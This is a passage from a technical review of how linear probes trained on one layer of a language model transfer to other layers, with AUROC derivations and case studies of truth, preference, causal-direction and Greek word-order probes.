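The first term on the right is the separation the probe already had at its own layer, which carries over in full. The second is what the layers in between add along the probe's direction. If they add the same amount there for every class, the separation doesn't change, however much they add in other directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so an update unrelated to the probe barely affects its separation. The separation therefore persists unless later layers cancel it, whether the probe reads meaning or a surface cue.

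Whether the probe still ranks sentences well also depends on how widely the scores spread within each class. Suppose the scores in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the activations in both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary along each direction. A probe w then gives scores with variance wᵀΣw in each class. Take one true and one false sentence at random. The difference between their scores is also Gaussian, with mean w · δ and variance 2wᵀΣw. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

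AUROC = Φ(w · δ / √(2wᵀΣw))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x, and δ and Σ belong to the layer under test. The formula is a standard result from signal detection theory, and Tsatsos and *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) both use it. According to the formula, a transferred probe can fail because later layers reduce the separation along w or because they add variation along w that is unrelated to the label.

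Transferring probes between models gives good evidence that shared coordinates matter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 come from different developers, but both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on one can be applied to the other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) swapped probes between them on trivia tasks. The swapped probes averaged an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.97 for probes trained and tested on the same model. The two models learned their coordinates separately, so coordinate 100 in one has no particular relation to coordinate 100 in the other. Tsatsos studied models related by further training, applying probes from four base models to two successors of each. On the probes' training dataset, with held-out prompt types, the AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

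### A cue and a meaning on two axes

To see what the formula implies for a shortcut, suppose activations have two coordinates, one for a surface cue such as the presence of "not" and one for truth. Within each class, the coordinates vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. At an early layer, activations encode the cue but not truth, so the separation δ is (2, 0). At a late layer, they encode both, so δ is (2, 3).

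When the variation is the same in every direction, the best linear probe points along δ. Only the probe's direction matters, so we can write the early probe as (1, 0) and the late probe as (2, 3). The formula gives the following AUROCs.

| Probe | Tested at the early layer | Tested at the late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Early, (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Late, (2, 3) | 0.78 | 0.995 |

In this example, treating successful transfer as a sign of meaning would favor the wrong probe. The early probe uses only the cue, yet it transfers without loss. Its separation is 2 and its spread is 1 at both layers, so its AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92 at each. The late probe gives more weight to meaning than to the cue, but it performs much worse at the early layer. Its separation there is 2 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 4 and its spread is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6, because the weight of 3 multiplies a coordinate that contains only noise.

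The example also shows that each off-diagonal score needs to be compared with two diagonal scores, one for the layer where the probe was trained and one for the layer where it was tested. The early probe scores 0.92 at both layers, so its score doesn't drop when it is applied to the late layer. But a probe trained at the late layer scores 0.995 there, so the late layer contains useful information that the early probe doesn't use. That information is meaning in this example, but in other cases it could be another cue.

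The outcome changes if later layers alter the cue. The next table shows the results of applying the early probe to the late layer in four cases, with a third coordinate added that the early layer doesn't use.

| What later layers do to the cue | Late separation (cue, meaning, third) | AUROC of the early probe |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it in place | (2, 3, 0) | 0.92 |
| Erase it | (0, 3, 0) | 0.50 |
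| Move it to the third coordinate | (0, 3, 2) | 0.50 |
| Reverse its sign | (−2, 3, 0) | 0.08 |

Erasing the cue and moving it give the same score, although moving it leaves all the information about the cue in the model. This is because the early probe measures only the first coordinate, which no longer carries the cue in either case. The same would happen to a probe for meaning if later layers moved the meaning to a different coordinate. If the cue stays in place but the noise on its coordinate doubles, the early probe's AUROC falls only partway, to 0.76.

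Differences in signal strength can also make a matrix lopsided. In one simulation by King and Dehaene, a single process grew stronger over time without changing its pattern. Classifiers transferred better from the strong signal to the weak one than from the weak to the strong, because a weak signal makes it harder to fit a good classifier. Poor transfer from a noisy early layer to a clear late one may therefore be due to a badly fitted early probe.

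### Comparing predictions or comparing weights

Comparing the probes' weights is quicker than scoring their predictions, but does not by itself show whether the probes make the same predictions. Weights are usually compared by the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, computed both a cosine matrix and a transfer matrix across layers, and distinguished probes that point the same way from probes that make the same predictions.

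Two probes can have a low cosine and still give similar scores, because the ordinary cosine counts every coordinate equally, however little the activations vary along it. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 1 on the first coordinate and only 0.01 on two others. The probes (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine of only 1/26, or 0.04, but their scores are almost identical because the coordinates on which they disagree hardly vary. Something similar may explain a result from Gilg and colleagues, who trained separate probes to predict which tasks a model would prefer when prompted to adopt different personas. The probes' weights had an average cosine of only 0.09, yet a probe from one persona predicted another's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44.

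Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weighted the cosine by the covariance of the test data, which gives the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_M(a, b) = aᵀCb / √(aᵀCa × bᵀCb)

Here a and b are the weight vectors, and C is the covariance of all the test activations, pooled across both classes. Directions along which the activations barely vary contribute almost nothing to the Mahalanobis cosine. In the three-coordinate example, it is 0.998.

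They tested the measure on truth probes for Llama-3.3-70B, training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another, always at layer 33. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two datasets' probes explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including one pair with a transfer AUROC of 0.99 and another with 0.60. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, R² ranged from 0.957 to 0.999 for the Mahalanobis cosine and from 0.012 to 0.553 for the ordinary cosine. These results all concern transfer between datasets, so they don't directly show how well the measure would work between layers.

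There is a mathematical reason to expect that it would. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* proves that, for Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the Mahalanobis cosine between any probe and the best probe for the test data depends on just two numbers. One is s, the transferred probe's separation divided by its spread, and the other is z, the same ratio for the best probe. If the classes are equally common,

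cos_M = (s / z) × √((4 + z²) / (4 + s²))

For given test data, z is fixed, so the cosine rises with s. AUROC equals Φ(s/√2), which rises with s along a curve of similar shape, so plotting AUROC against the cosine gives nearly a straight line. The proof doesn't depend on where the transferred probe came from, so it also applies to a probe from another layer.

In the two-axis example, the ordinary cosine between the early and late probes is 0.55 in either direction, so it can't predict that one transfer gives 0.92 and the other 0.78. The Mahalanobis cosine uses the covariance of the layer under test, so it is 0.81 for the early probe at the late layer and 0.69 for the late probe at the early layer.

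Tsatsos shows that when the noise is the same in every direction, the ordinary cosine equals the share of the available separation, in units of the spread, that a transferred probe keeps. In the example, both transfers keep 55%, but the late layer has more separation available. Real activations don't fit the equal-noise assumption well. In the four distilled models he tested (models trained on the outputs of a stronger one), the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. Under the equal-noise assumption, a transferred probe would keep 82% to 86% of the separation, but the probes kept 88% to 98%.

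Cosines also depend on how the coordinates are scaled. When Tsatsos compared directions without first scaling the coordinates, a few with very large values dominated, and the cosine for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he held out. He concluded that measuring transfer directly is better than inferring it from angles. The same advice applies to layers, especially since the Mahalanobis cosine already requires activations from the test layer. With those activations and their labels, a researcher can score the probe itself, and the cosine is more useful for explaining the transfer score than for replacing it.

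## Interpreting a failure to transfer between layers

A probe trained at one layer can score near 0.5 at another for any of five reasons, so the low score alone doesn't show that the probe had found a surface cue. Only one of the reasons involves a cue that the model later drops, and it can apply only when the probe is moved forward, from an early layer to a late one. A probe moved backward may depend on a concept that the model hasn't computed yet. The other three reasons apply in both directions.

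| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers discarded the cue that the probe used | Train a new probe for the cue itself at the test layer | The new cue probe is near chance |
| The same information moved to other directions | Fit a linear map between the two layers without labels, and carry the probe through it | The score recovers |
| The overall scale or offset changed | Compare AUROC with accuracy, then refit only the threshold | AUROC was never low, and accuracy recovers |
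| A few very large dimensions dominate the score | Drop those coordinates and refit the probes | The score recovers without a map |
| The model has not yet computed the concept | Train a new probe for the label at the test layer, and test it on a second dataset | The new probe is near chance on the second dataset |

The diagonal of the transfer matrix already contains the score of a probe trained on the label at the test layer, so there is no need to train a new one. If that score is near chance, the layer has no linearly readable information about the label, and no transferred probe could have succeeded. If it is high, the transferred probe missed information that predicts the label, but at an early layer that information may be a surface cue rather than the concept.

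Testing probes on a different dataset at the same layer can help explain a failure to transfer between layers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained probes for the direction of a causal relation on 160 questions about everyday things, then tested them on questions with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Up to layer 16, the probes did little better than chance on the nonsense questions. At layer 24, the probe scored 0.844 and 0.913 on two sets of them. The paper attributes the poor results at earlier layers to probes picking up the particular things mentioned in the training questions. If so, a probe from layer 24 should fail at layer 10 even if it does detect causal direction.

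### Scale, offset and very large dimensions

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that the average length of the activation vector rises from layer to layer. If every coordinate grows by the same factor, AUROC doesn't change and only the old threshold fails, as with a constant offset.

Uneven growth is more serious. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas the largest values in Llama-3-8B rose gradually to only 30 or 40 in the final layers. In the models with very large values, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variation at the middle layers. In the other models, it took hundreds of directions to account for the same share.

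Even a small weight on such a coordinate can spoil a probe. Suppose a probe separates the classes by 2, its scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and it also puts a weight of 0.05 on a coordinate unrelated to the label. At the training layer, that coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the AUROC is 0.92. If the standard deviation rises to 100 at the test layer, the coordinate adds noise with a standard deviation of 5, and the AUROC drops to 0.61. The cue and the concept have not changed, and deleting the coordinate restores the AUROC to 0.92.

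The large coordinates that lower AUROC are those that vary between texts. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) describes "massive activations" as nearly constant, and a constant only adds an offset to the probe's scores, which does not change AUROC.

Large values can also create a misleading boundary in the matrix. They typically appear in the early layers of a transformer and then persist through the residual stream, according to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). Probes may therefore transfer well among the layers before the large values appear and among the layers after, but badly between the two groups. A model switching from surface cues to meaning would produce the same pattern. To check, a researcher can drop the few coordinates with the highest variance at any layer, refit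 all the probes and see whether the boundary remains. The diagonal needs checking as well, because the dropped coordinates may have carried information about the label.

### Representational drift and the tuned lens

Representational drift is a change from layer to layer in the directions that represent the same information in a model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, studied it while trying to fix an older tool, the logit lens. The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and uses the model's final step to convert it into probabilities for the next token. It works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction at more than half the layers was often the input token.

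The tuned lens adds a correction before that final step:

prediction = final step applied to (A·h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and offset b, which Belrose and colleagues call a translator. They trained each translator to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

They then applied each layer's translator to the other layers of Pythia 12B. The transfer penalty is how much the lens's prediction error rises when a translator is moved from its own layer to another. Penalties were low overall, especially between nearby layers. The more similar two layers' covariance matrices were, the lower the transfer penalty between them, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

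That correlation is useful because comparing covariances requires no labels, so a researcher can find out in advance where probes are likely to transfer badly for reasons unrelated to the concept. The correlation doesn't prove that changes in covariance cause the penalties, since both also depend on how far apart the layers are. It also may not carry over to probes, because a lens uses much of the activation to predict tens of thousands of possible tokens, while a probe uses one direction, which may drift more or less than the rest.

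The penalties were also asymmetric. In Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from then on. Translators trained on layers with these outliers did worse on layers without them than the other way round. When Belrose and colleagues left the two dimensions out of the covariance comparison, the sharp break disappeared and similarity declined smoothly with distance. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found the opposite asymmetry in BERT, where maps trained to recover the input token generalised considerably worse to later layers than to earlier ones. An asymmetric transfer matrix is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe reads cues or concepts, because lenses and token-recovery maps produce asymmetric matrices without concept labels.

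A direction's rotation also needs to be compared with controls. When Tsatsos compared base models with their distilled successors, he also measured 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety. They rotated about as much as the safety direction did, and the amount of rotation didn't predict how much a transferred probe's score changed. The equivalent check for layers is to build transfer matrices for a few unrelated properties of the same texts. If every property fails to transfer between layers 10 and 25, a truth probe's failure there is weak evidence of anything specific to truth.

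Drift may not fully explain a failure to transfer either. Lawson and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from all layers of a model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. For any one token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied between tokens. They had expected features to stay active once they appeared, as the additive residual stream suggests. Aligning the layers first with the tuned lens made little difference. The result may be partly due to the method, which typically kept only the 32 strongest features per activation, so a feature could drop out because others had grown.

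### Correcting drift with a linear map

If the information has only moved, a linear map can bring it back. The map has to run from the test layer j to the training layer i, because the probe needs activations of the kind it was trained on:

h(i) ≈ M·h(j) + b

A regression on ordinary text supplies M and b, without any concept labels. Substituting this into the probe's score gives

w · h(i) ≈ (Mᵀw) · h(j) + w · b

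so the carried probe is Mᵀw, and the last term is a constant that doesn't affect AUROC. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses this rule to move probes between models. Unlike direct transfer, such a map can separate a cue that later layers moved from one that they erased, even if the researcher doesn't know what the cue is. If the cue has moved, the regression finds it and the carried probe works again. If it is gone, the score stays near 0.5.

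Maps between the layers of one model fit fairly well. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted one for every pair of layers in GPT-2 and BERT in *Jump to Conclusions*, using 9,000 random sentences. Throughout both models, the maps predicted later activations better than the unchanged earlier activation did, which is what direct transfer of a probe relies on. In BERT, the unchanged activation failed to predict the later one between most pairs of layers. BERT rescales the residual stream after every addition, so its layers don't form the plain sum that makes direct transfer likely to work in newer models.

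Two experiments show that such maps can recover a probe's performance, though neither moved probes between layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between models from three families. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tracked probes while a model continued to train. The probes fell to near chance within 1,500 training steps, and a map fitted without labels restored them in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the loss. The rest required stretching or mixing about 16 to 64 directions, so a researcher who allows only rotations may mistake drift for lost information.

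### When the map learns the task

The regression has to exclude the labels. If the researcher trains M to make the transferred probe predict the label, Mᵀw can become any direction. Training the map is then the same as training a new probe at the test layer, and it succeeds whenever a new probe would, regardless of what the original probe found.

Work on model stitching, which joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a learned map, shows that such maps can mislead. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) were surprised that layers far apart could be joined with high accuracy. They suggested that the maps produced different activations that happened to give similar results, rather than the activations the receiving layer normally gets.

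Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this on image classifiers. They trained some maps on the classification task and fitted others only to match the receiving layer's activations. They then checked whether each method rated a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the network. The matching maps did so every time, but the task-trained maps did so only 63.75% of the time in one type of network and 24.17% in the other. Every task-trained map had started out as a matching map, so training on the task made the comparison worse.

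The tuned lens needs no labels because its training target is the model's own final prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) notes that a lens trained on the correct answers loses the guarantee that it adds no information. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the standard lens, by fitting every layer to the final prediction, may hide intermediate steps of the computation, which are often what a probe is meant to find. Matching activations directly is therefore the safer way to transfer a probe between layers.

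Even a map fitted without labels can build a feature that doesn't exist on its own in the source layer. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, used linear maps to sort a model's features into those carried forward from earlier layers and those newly computed. Maps over one layer predicted many features almost perfectly, and accuracy mostly declined over longer distances. But they note that their method can't distinguish a feature carried forward from one that the map assembles by combining several earlier features.

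For a truth probe, this matters most in backward transfer. Suppose that false sentences often contain "not" in the text used for the regression, and that the early layer encodes the word "not" but does not encode truth. The best linear prediction of the late layer's truth coordinate is then partly a "not" detector, so a probe that reads truth in the late layer relies partly on "not" once the map carries it to the early layer. The regression text should be unrelated to the probe's dataset, and preferably the suspected cue should not correlate with the label in that text. It also helps to carry probes trained on shuffled labels through the same map and to measure the map's fit on held-out text.

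### Early and late blocks in a preference probe

Gilg and colleagues found a clear case of failed transfer in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 62 layers. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a utility score for each task to these choices, and trained probes to predict the scores from the activation at the end of the user's message. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was already about 0.6 at layer 2 and rose smoothly to about 0.83 at layer 32.

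The probes fell into two groups, one from layers 2 to 17 and the other from layers 29 to 59. Late probes had cosines of at least 0.5 with each other, and at least 0.8 with their neighbours, but were almost perpendicular to early probes. Among layers from about 26 onward, a probe from any layer predicted utilities well at any other, but probes transferred poorly between early and late layers in both directions. Gilg and colleagues concluded that preference is a single axis that stays stable across most of the network.

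The matrix supports them for layers 26 onward, a little over half of the model, but it doesn't show what the early probes found. Utility depends heavily on topic, and harmful requests have very low utility for Gemma, so a probe at layer 2 could reach 0.6 largely from vocabulary. It could also be detecting a rough evaluation that later layers represent in other directions. Testing the early probes on topics left out of training, or fitting a map without labels, would help distinguish these explanations.

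Other experiments provide evidence that the late direction is more than a description of the task. Gilg and colleagues trained a baseline to predict the same utilities from vectors produced by Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate text encoder. The probes predicted them better than the baseline on both models studied, Gemma and Qwen-3.5-122B, and the gap widened on topics left out of training. They then paired 500 harmful tasks with benign rewrites and filled in the model's turn with a response that fulfilled the request. With no persona prompt, the layer-32 probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower on average. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored them 1.15 points higher. Given the same conversations, the encoder baseline scored the harmful versions lower in both conditions, by 3.23 points without the persona prompt and 1.01 points with it.

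This is good evidence that the probe responds to something beyond the content of the task, but the clean reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the researchers took the activation at the end of the response. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap shrank without reversing. The encoder is also not a purely descriptive baseline. The researchers trained its probe on the same utilities, and that probe did reverse on true and false statements when the prompt instructed the model to lie.

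Gilg and colleagues tested the probe causally by steering, adding the layer-23 probe's direction to the activations of one task's tokens and subtracting it from those of the other. Varying the strength changed the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99%, while a random direction had no effect. A direction that merely described the text would be unlikely to control choices this way. However, steering worked best at layers 17 to 26, before the late block begins, and its effect collapsed above layer 35, although probes there still predicted utilities well. In Qwen, steering hardly worked, even though the probe was more accurate than Gemma's at the steering layer.

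Two further tests weaken the case for a single axis. Deleting the probe's direction from Gemma's activations left about 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, so the model doesn't need that direction to choose. The second test was to delete a probe's direction at layer 32 and train a new probe on what was left, repeatedly. The new probes predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but failed on unfamiliar ones. Several directions at one layer can therefore predict the same label, and most of them may depend on topic, which the transfer matrix alone would not show.

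### Below-chance transfer in Greek sentences

Zacharopoulos and colleagues found that a probe trained on late layers did worse than chance on early ones. They used 128 Greek sentences of the type "The teacher that the student likes is leaving". Greek marks who does what with case endings, so the relative clause can put either the subject or the verb first without changing the meaning. The probes had to tell these two orders apart in Llama-Krikri-8B, a Greek-English model. Probes trained at one layer transferred broadly among layers 5 to 19. But the probe trained on layers 20 to 31 together labelled nearly every early-layer sentence as subject-first, the standard order (98.0% of the subject-first sentences and 99.3% of the verb-first ones).

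The probe labelled 2.0% of the standard sentences and 0.7% of the verb-first sentences as verb-first. These percentages reflect a shifted threshold. They are consistent with any AUROC from about 0.01 to 0.98, because the probe could have ranked the sentences on the "standard" side in any order.

The evidence for a reversed ranking is that the AUROC was significantly below 0.5 at several consecutive early layers. But a statistically significant reversal can still be small. An AUROC of 0.45, for example, would mean that the ranking was nearly random and only slightly reversed.

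A transferred probe can rank the classes in reverse even when the model has reversed nothing. Suppose two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.9. At a late layer, the positive class is higher by 1.5 on the first coordinate and by 0.5 on the second. The best linear probe is proportional to (1.05, −0.85). It subtracts the second coordinate, even though the positive class is higher on it, because this cancels noise that the two coordinates share. Its AUROC is 0.96. At an early layer, the classes differ only by 0.5 on the second coordinate, and the same probe scores 0.26. To check for this, a researcher can repeat the transfer using the difference between the class averages, which doesn't adjust for shared noise. In this example, that direction scores 0.54 at the early layer, so the reversal disappears. If the model had flipped a coordinate's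 sign, the difference between the averages on that coordinate would flip too.

Zacharopoulos and colleagues argue for a real reversal, in which late layers recode word order toward the standard form. Their best evidence is that the probe's weights changed sign together around layer 22, so features that had indicated verb-first order now indicated standard order. The pattern also appeared with 1,024 sentences and in two related models, so it is unlikely to be noise. They reject simple loss of information because it predicts scores near chance, not a 99.3% bias toward one class. That argument is weaker, because an offset between early and late layers would produce the same bias whether or not the late layers had lost information.

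The probe's features make "recoding" harder to interpret. For each sentence and layer, the probe received four summary statistics calculated across the tokens, rather than the activations themselves: the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the values are) and the kurtosis (how heavy the extremes are). The argument that separations persist in the residual stream applies to weighted sums of the activation, and the mean is the only one of the four statistics that is a weighted sum. If verb-first sentences have more variable activations at layer 10 and less variable ones at layer 25, the weight on variance changes sign, even though the directions that encode word order may not have changed.

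The late probe's training data was also weak. Word order became harder to detect with depth, and scores approached chance in the final layers, so the data combined several weakly informative layers with layers from both sides of the change at layer 22. The results do show that the relation between word order and these four statistics reverses. It is still unclear whether the model rewrites verb-first sentences toward the standard order, and Zacharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that establishing this would take a causal intervention. Repeating the transfer on the activations themselves would be an easier first step.

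## Cases where disagreement between layers did mark a surface cue

The truth probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on early layers pointed in different directions from those trained on later layers. The early-layer probes also ranked negated sentences the wrong way round. This is the clearest case here of disagreement between layers coinciding with a probe that had found something other than the intended concept.

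### Truth probes on nine tasks

Poulis and colleagues probed four models that follow instructions: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They drew 1,000 to 2,000 statements from each of nine tasks, and half of the statements were true. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | What each statement claims | Layers where probes become accurate |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | A city is in a country | Early to middle |
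| F1 | A city is not in a country | Early to middle |
| F2 | Two such facts both hold | Early to middle |
| F3 | A given number of two listed cities are in a country | Early to middle |
| F4, F5 | The same for five cities, or for six cities and two countries | Late |
| A1, A2, A3 | A calculation with one, two or three operations has a given result | Late |

For each task and layer, they trained a linear probe on 70% of the statements. They centred the activations and added no constant to the scores, so training could adjust only the direction.

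On plain statements about cities (F0), the probes were almost perfect from layer 4. Poulis and colleagues then applied each probe, at its own layer, to the negated statements (F1). At layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, so nearly every true negated statement scored below nearly every false one. A shifted threshold or a loss of signal would not produce this reversal. In the middle layers, probes trained on plain statements ranked negated ones correctly. Someone looking only at F0 scores would have seen no difference between a probe from layer 5 and one from layer 20.

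### What the early probes detect

The plain statements never contain "not", so the early probes can't have learned to detect that word. A detector for "not" would also have an AUROC of 0.5 on F1, since every statement there contains it. An AUROC near 0 requires a feature that correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones. One such feature is whether the city and country match. Paris and France match in "The city of Paris is in France", which is true, and also in "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false.

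Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity (whether a sentence is plain or negated), which they class as a surface feature. That description is imprecise, because the early probes detect whether a city and a country match, and a bag of words can't do that without some knowledge of which names go together. The match is a shallower property than truth, since it ignores the "not", but it is less superficial than length or word choice.

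In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions, one for truth in general and one that separates true from false statements according to their polarity. To see how this works, let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out noise and everything unrelated to truth,

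activation = average + t·G + t·p·P

Here G is the general truth direction and P is the polarity-dependent one. For the city statements, t·p is +1 exactly when the city and the country match. True and false plain statements differ by 2(G + P), and true and false negated statements differ by 2(G − P). If the noise is the same in every direction, a probe trained on plain statements points along G + P. If G and P are also perpendicular, this probe separates the negated statements by

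2(G + P) · (G − P) = 2(|G|² − |P|²)

The ranking is therefore reversed when P is longer than G, random when they are equally long, and correct when G is longer.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance the general and polarity-dependent directions each explain. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, the only layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more, and the polarity-dependent direction's share was falling. Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-direction picture describes a stage of the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

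These shares can stand in for |G|² and |P|² in the formula. The cosine between the plain and negated truth directions is then (0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58 at layer 7, and 0 at layer 12. If the true and false statements are six standard deviations apart at both layers, a probe with an AUROC of 1.00 on plain statements would score 0.007 on negated ones at layer 7 and 0.5 at layer 12. The calculation reproduces the reversal, but it is rough because the two directions together cover only about half to two thirds of the truth-related variance.

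### Earlier evidence of the negation failure

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained classifiers to detect true statements from a model's activations. By 2023, B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had tested classifiers of this kind and found that they failed on statements containing "not". In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reported a roughly 20% loss of accuracy, much milder than the complete reversal in Llama's early layers.

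Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, traced the failure through the layers of LLaMA-13B. They compared the direction from false to true in 1,496 city statements with the corresponding direction in the negated versions. At layer 6 the activations were uninformative. At layer 8 the two directions were opposite, and by layer 10 they were perpendicular. The formula predicts this sequence as G grows to match P, and here it appeared in an older model and without any trained probe. Marks and Tegmark gave a similar explanation. They proposed that a feature that correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other appears first, and that a truth feature appears alongside it a few layers later.

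They also found the problem in sentences without negation. At layer 13, the truth directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were still roughly opposite, even though those for plain and negated city statements were already perpendicular. The depth at which a probe becomes reliable therefore depends on the kind of statement.

The early feature might also be the likelihood of the text, which Marks and Tegmark note is negatively correlated with truth in the negated city statements. To test this, they trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text, and these probes generally did poorly at detecting truth. But the test used layer 13, after the reversal had ended, so likelihood could still be part of what probes detect at layer 8.

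Intervening on the model gives better evidence that the polarity-dependent part is a distraction. If the training data contain plain and negated statements in equal numbers, t·p is unrelated to t, so P does not help a probe predict t. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on plain statements alone and on both kinds, then added or subtracted the resulting directions inside LLaMA-13B while it judged statements about Spanish words. They scored each intervention so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model judged true statements to be false as confidently as it judged false ones. Subtracting the direction learned from plain statements alone scored 0.24, and subtracting the one learned from both kinds scored 0.58. In the opposite test, where they added the directions to make false statements look true, the scores were 0.52 and 0.66. The direction learned from both kinds, which leaves out the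 cue, had more influence on the model's answers, as one would expect if it is closer to what the model uses.

Separating the two directions also helped Bürger and colleagues detect lies. Using the general direction, they detected simple lies with 95% accuracy and more complex, realistic ones with 82%. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger conceded that the general direction might be a combination of other features, since nobody can test every change in the data.

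### Early and late truth directions

Poulis and colleagues computed the cosine between the probes from every pair of layers. For tasks F0 to F3, the probe directions changed sharply in the middle layers. Early probes pointed in various directions, while late probes were more similar to each other. The change came at about the depth where probes trained on plain statements stop failing on negated statements. The matrix for F0 uses only plain statements, so a researcher who hadn't thought to test negation could still have seen the warning.

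Low cosines between early probes often mean only that the probes fit poorly, because a probe that barely beats chance has a largely arbitrary direction. Poor fit doesn't explain F0 well, since its probes were almost perfect from layer 4. It may explain the arithmetic and counting tasks, where early probes did badly and the directions converged less clearly. Drift remains a rival explanation for F0, but it would not on its own make the early probes reverse their ranking at their own layer.

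The depth at which probes became accurate revealed a second shortcut. Task F3 is meant to test counting, but it lists only two cities, so the model can check each one and compare instead of counting. Probes for F3 became accurate early, like those for simple retrieval, while probes for longer lists became accurate late. Performance dropped when Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list from two cities to three, but adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on the five-city task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on that task. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that length is a possible confound, because the harder statements are also longer.

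There is some evidence that the late direction is closer to truth in general. At layer 25, a probe trained only on one-operation arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on tasks F0 to F2. Sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 contain no cities, countries or negation, so a match between place names can't explain that transfer.

The late direction is still far from universal. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it made the probes for F0 to F2 almost perpendicular to the original ones. A meaningless opening, "Green table running bright", also changed the directions, but less. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma added context to statements and found a more favourable pattern in four models. Truth directions with and without the context were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones.

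Azizian and colleagues got more pessimistic results when they trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, most probes transferred badly between seven question sets. General-knowledge questions were an exception, but biology and mathematics stayed separate. This doesn't contradict the results on cities, because the correctness of a model's answer is a different label from the truth of a given sentence. But it does mean that using a late layer doesn't guarantee that a probe has found a general concept.

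### Causal direction with nonsense words

The probes for causal direction in *Causal Tongue-Tie* show a similar pattern across layers, transferring to nonsense words only at later ones. They had to tell whether a question asks if the first thing causes the second or the second causes the first. The familiar questions come from the CLadder benchmark and the nonsense ones from CounterBench. The table gives accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with each probe tested at its own layer.

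| Layer | Nonsense, first set | Nonsense, second set | Familiar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.506 | 0.988 |
| 8 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.975 |
| 12 | 0.594 | 0.575 | 0.981 |
| 16 | 0.506 | 0.606 | 0.994 |
| 20 | 0.769 | 0.894 | 0.981 |
| 24 | 0.844 | 0.913 | 0.981 |
| 28 | 0.725 | 0.850 | 0.950 |

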